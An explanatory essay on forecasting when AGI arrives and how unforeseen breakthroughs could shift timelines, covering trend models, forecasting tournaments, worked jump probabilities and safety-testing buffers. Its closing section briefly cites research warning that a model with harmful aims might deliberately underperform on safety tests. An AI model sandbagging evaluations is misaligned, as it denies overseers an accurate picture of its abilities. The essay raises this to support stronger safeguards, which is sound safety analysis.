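This method handles discoveries no one has thought of yet better than the others do, because it counts whatever invention completes AGI as a success and needs no list of candidates. A smaller breakthrough changes the forecast only if trials are measured in compute. If each doubling of compute is a trial, a thousandfold fall in its price would allow about ten trials at once. The method's weak point is p, the chance that a trial succeeds, because estimating it requires a judgement about which past technologies resemble AGI.

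AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, updated its own model in 2026. It predicts when an "automated coder" will arrive, a system so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The group's preferred method extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In its simplest form,

time left = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

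Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, puts present uplift at 2, the target at 20 and the doubling time at five months. That gives 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. A discovery that doubled the present gain overnight would bring the date forward by five months, but the formula doesn't include a probability for such a discovery.

The group also extrapolated company revenue and METR's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of tasks an AI system can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. However, all three extend trends from the same few years, so if one failed to account for a new discovery, the others would too.

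In the 2025 version, Kokotajlo wondered whether to give new paradigms a percentage chance per year of changing the slope. He widened the forecast in both directions that year, with a 9% chance of a dramatic advance by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050. The 2026 update does not describe a yearly chance of a new paradigm changing the slope.

His two co-authors moved their dates later to allow for "unknown unknowns". One of them, Brendan, lowered the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from the model's 70% to 60%, and the chance by 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. The other, Eli, thought such corrections had helped before. The group's earlier model had given December 2028 for a similar milestone, but he had forecast 2030, which later looked more accurate to him.

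Forecasters have good reasons to expect delays that a model leaves out, such as a shortage of training data. But moving the whole forecast later to account for them hides the possibility of a breakthrough, which would bring the dates forward. Allowing for delays and breakthroughs separately would widen the forecast at both ends.

Ordinary assumptions can matter even more. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that the AI Futures model has 33 parameters. One of them, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, could by itself move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

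Experts on a forecasting panel can allow for unknown breakthroughs because they don't have to follow a formula that excludes them. The Forecasting Research Institute, for example, runs large studies in which specialists and superforecasters estimate probabilities. But if a panel gives an event a 10% chance, readers can't tell how much of that comes from possible breakthroughs. The organizers could show this by asking panelists for the chance of a tenfold jump in efficiency, then for the chance of the event with and without one.

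### The argument that a jump near human-level AI is unlikely

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* argues that forecasters should by default expect no large jump. Jumps worth more than ten years of progress are rare on measures that people care about, so anyone who expects one needs a reason to think AGI is special. AI Impacts examined several proposed reasons and found none convincing, though it considers the question open.

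One proposed reason is the gap in ability between humans and other apes, which Yudkowsky also cites. AI Impacts replies that evolution was not selecting for skill in science or engineering, which may be why other apes are poor at them. Human success may also owe more to language and shared knowledge than to individual intelligence. If a bigger brain, or more hardware, were such an easy way to gain ability, developers should already be using a lot of hardware by the time their systems approach human level.

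AI progress could also jump if intelligence depends on one simple algorithm that somebody finds in a single step. AI Impacts answers that people have invented many simple things and jumps have still been rare. It says it would change its mind if intelligence proved unusually simple among inventions and if simple inventions turned out to cause jumps often.

Quickly running a huge number of copies of an AGI system would not by itself cause a jump, though some people expect it to. All software can be copied quickly. A new audio player can spread to millions of machines without causing great change, because each machine already has one that is only slightly worse. Copying therefore amplifies a jump that has already happened. This argument is persuasive if AI improves gradually, but it gives little reason to rule out a jump if an unknown algorithm suddenly makes existing chips far more useful.

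The argument about feedback has changed most since AI Impacts wrote its page. AI Impacts noted that feedback loops are common but seldom run fast enough to dominate, and that quantitative models pointing to very fast growth would strengthen the argument. Such models now exist, though their results differ. In the 2025 AI Futures model, with one author's settings, better research judgement alone made each doubling of AI's research speed-up faster than the last in 38% of simulations, while in the median case each doubling took 20% longer than the last. The 2026 version also includes the time needed to train new models, which makes the fastest outcomes less likely.

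The low base rate covers only jumps of ten years or more, so it is weak evidence about the one- or two-year jumps that are more realistic for AI.

### How well forecasters have done

AI forecasters have had some success with well-measured targets. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) describes a 1995 textbook that extrapolated from the ratings of chess programs since 1965 and correctly predicted that a computer would overtake the world champion in 1997. Most other early forecasts did poorly, perhaps because they were about general machine intelligence, which nobody knew how to measure.

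The best recent test is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 participants and the 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

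| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The domain experts were more accurate on the AI questions, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions.

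Participants made the opposite mistake about climate technology, overestimating its progress. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters' median forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide captured directly from the air was 32 times too high, and the experts' was 60 times too high. A forecaster who concluded from the AI results that every technology would arrive early would have done badly on these questions.

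Breakthroughs probably explain only part of the misses on AI. The olympiad result is the miss a breakthrough most likely explains, because the first reasoning models appeared ten months earlier and their training worked especially well on mathematics. Reasoning models cannot explain the forecasts that were failing before they appeared. According to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page by campaigners who want to stop such AI, the forecasting site Metaculus's estimate for the first general AI moved from 2049 in 2021 to 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023.

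Underestimated trends can explain much of the remaining forecast error. A later model by Davidson, which added AI's help with research to Cotra's approach, predicted AGI in 2040. AI Futures Project reports that computing and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had assumed. With the newer data, the same model gives a median AGI date in the late 2020s or early 2030s, without an added term for breakthroughs.

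The tournament gives some support to this explanation, because individual forecasters did no better overall than a rule that extended the current trend. But the Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to quantities that changed slowly and to unlikely events that did not happen, so the result does not show that the rule would have predicted AI's scores.

Some recent forecasts have predicted faster progress than occurred. AI Futures Project compared events with *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario it published in April 2025, and found that progress had been 70% to 90% as fast as predicted. The group has also revised its dates in both directions. In late 2025 it rebuilt its model, which moved its forecast for full automation of coding three to five years later, mainly because the old model had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before that point. The group says rebuilding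 the model changed its view more than new evidence about AI had. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a discovery that raised it a hundredfold would equal about two years of growth, so correcting the model shifted the forecast more than even a discovery that large would.

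Accuracy so far doesn't show whose long-range forecasts to trust. In the tournament, forecasters' short-run accuracy had no significant link to their views about risks by 2100. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%.

### A forecast with jumps, step by step

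Suppose an AI system able to run a research project alone would need 10,000 times more effective compute than today's systems use. Genewein and colleagues estimate growth by multiplying yearly gains of 1.5-fold in hardware, 2.5-fold in investment and 3-fold in algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. At tenfold growth a year, such a system would be four years away.

If a jump multiplies effective compute by k, the system reaches the target after T years when

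10^T × k ≥ 10,000

A hundredfold jump at any time in the first two years therefore brings the date forward to two years from now. The chance of this depends on how often jumps occur and how many of them are that large.

A low estimate combines Sempere's rate of 2% a year with the Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of 1, in which 3% of jumps exceed a hundredfold. The yearly chance of such a jump is then 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.06%, and the chance over two years is about 0.1%. A high estimate uses a rate of 10% and an exponent of 0.5, in which case 17% of jumps are that large. The yearly chance is then 1.7%, and the chance over two years is about 3%. The high estimate is 28 times the low one. Neither pair of inputs is absurd, and AI's record is too short for us to choose between them.

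A balanced forecast also needs some chance of slower growth. Suppose there is a 30% chance that investment stops growing now. If it does, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year (1.5 × 3), and reaching the target would take 6.1 years. The table combines this scenario with each pair of estimates, counting only single jumps.

| | No jumps | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target reached within two years | 0% | 0.09% | 2.8% |
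| Target reached in under four years | 0% | 6% | 28% |
| Target takes more than four years | 30% | 30% | 26% |
| Median | 4 years | 4 years | 4 years |

The median stays at exactly four years because the chance of an earlier arrival never reaches half. In practice, nobody knows the trend exactly. If, without jumps, there were an 80% chance of reaching the target in about 2.5 to 6.3 years, the median would be about three weeks earlier under the low estimate and four or five months earlier under the high estimate.

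Uncertainty about the ordinary trend has a larger effect on the median. The target is 2.7 years away if effective compute grows 30-fold a year and 5.7 years away if it grows fivefold. A forecaster who wants a better median estimate should therefore study the growth of investment and algorithmic efficiency before unknown discoveries, while someone planning for an emergency needs the first row of the table.

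Kokotajlo's idea of a change in slope is easy to add. If the yearly gain rose from tenfold to a hundredfold after t years, the target would arrive after

t + (4 − t)/2 = 2 + t/2 years

A change in slope today would have the same effect on this target as a hundredfold jump, and a change a year from now would mean reaching the target 2.5 years from today. Changes in slope are also more familiar than large jumps, since the growth rate of AI capability roughly doubled in 2024. If AI-driven research raises the rate of discovery, both jumps and changes in slope become more likely.

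AI Futures Project suggests a rule of thumb: expect a trend to last about as long as it already has. Five years of data can reasonably support a four-year forecast, but not a thirty-year one.

### How to respond to a claimed breakthrough

When somebody announces a breakthrough, a forecaster should first update on whether it is real. Bayes' rule does this by multiplying the odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of it if the claim is false)

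Suppose that one in 100 claims of this kind is true, and that another laboratory confirms 80% of true claims and 5% of false ones. One confirmation multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 16, raising the probability from 1% to 14%. A second, independent confirmation raises it to 72%. If the first attempt to confirm the claim fails, the probability falls to about 0.2%.

Confirmations of a result count as separate evidence only if the same source of error, such as the impurity in LK-99, could not have affected them all. Testing a purer sample of LK-99 was therefore more informative than repeating the original experiment.

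The next questions are whether the discovery works at full scale, whether factories can make it in time, and how much of the total cost it affects. Take a claimed 1,000-fold gain in a chip's energy efficiency that two laboratories have confirmed. If the chance that it works in a complete system is 30%, and the chance of mass production within four years is 50%, the overall probability is

0.72 × 0.3 × 0.5 ≈ 11%

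Even then, a data centre short of power could do only about 1.7 times as much computing, which is less than three months of growth at tenfold a year. Announcing a thousandfold breakthrough should therefore move the average forecast for the four-year target by about nine days.

The main question about a new algorithm is how much compute it saves at larger scales, so researchers should measure the saving at several sizes. If a method reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.5 at 10¹⁸ operations and by a factor of 3 at 10²⁰, its advantage has doubled with a hundredfold increase in compute. If that pattern continued, the factor would reach 24 at 10²⁶. The extrapolation could easily fail, but the result would justify an expensive test at an intermediate size.

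Some claims are much quicker to check than others. In November 2026, Zvi's weekly AI newsletter *AI #196* reported that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Anthropic used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean code to 76,000. A computer checks the proof, so outsiders need only confirm that the code states the right theorem. No comparable check exists for a new material, because somebody has to make it and measure it.

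### Early signs

Visible signs, such as working test chips and large factory orders, precede new hardware, but a new algorithm may arrive with almost no warning. Regular reports from developers would help forecasters notice one. The same newsletter described how OpenAI had published the perplexity of its base models over time and called on other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of eight means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. A sudden fall below the trend could reveal a jump in progress before the finished product appeared. Companies would also have to report how much computation each model used, so that outsiders could tell whether the fall came from a better algorithm or from more computation.

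Tracking only base-model results would miss some important advances. Base models have not yet gone through the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models, so their results would hardly have shown the 2024 break. Developers would need to report the gains from later training separately.

The behaviour of people with inside knowledge can also be a sign of an undisclosed breakthrough. In December 2026, Zvi reported in *AI #197* that American security agencies had issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. The agencies joined several large technology companies in urging a rapid move to encryption that quantum computers could not break. The details were still unclear, but outsiders could reasonably infer that something important had happened. A similar warning about AI might reach the public before news of the discovery behind it.

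### Safety tests and sudden gains

AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities, and many safety plans rely on finding weaker "precursor" abilities first. For instance, a model that can carry out parts of a cyberattack might appear well before one that can carry out the whole attack. If a model lacks the precursor, the company assumes it can safely keep scaling up by some amount, which some companies call a safety buffer.

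Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations cannot predict discontinuous progress. A dangerous ability may follow its precursor more closely than expected, so that a model gains both before the next test. The two may also appear together, for example if one new training method produces both. DeepMind's assumption of approximate continuity rules out these cases only while inputs such as compute grow gradually.

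A model's capabilities can jump even after it has passed its safety tests. Barnett and Thiergart cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common type of software flaw. With better tools and instructions from other researchers, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. A test shows what the testers could get a model to do, and others may later get it to do more.

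A company can calculate how large a buffer it needs. If effective compute grows g-fold a year, tests are Δ years apart, and the company wants to withstand one k-fold jump between tests, then

required margin = g^Δ × k

The table uses tenfold yearly growth.

| Time between tests | No jump | Tenfold jump | Hundredfold jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10-fold | 100-fold | 1,000-fold |
| 3 months | 1.8-fold | 18-fold | 178-fold |
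| 1 month | 1.2-fold | 12-fold | 121-fold |

More frequent testing reduces the safety margin needed for ordinary growth, but not the margin needed for a jump caused by an unknown breakthrough. Preparing for a hundredfold jump would mean adding safeguards at least two years before they would be needed if progress followed the trend. Companies are unlikely to do this for every risk, but it may be justified for the most severe ones.

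Testing AI models after important changes would be more useful than testing them only on a fixed schedule. Companies could run another round of tests before wider use whenever they adopt a new training method, give a model a new set of tools or see a score far above the trend. They could also test partly trained models to detect a sudden gain before training finishes.

Fast re-testing works best against human misuse, because a company that finds a dangerous ability after training can still decide not to release the model. Once anyone can download a model's parameters, the company can't recall it, so the safety margin has to be large enough before release. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model with harmful aims of its own could be dangerous during training or internal use, and might deliberately do badly on tests. To guard against that risk, the company would need to strictly limit the model's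 access to computers and networks from the start of training, regardless of its latest test results.
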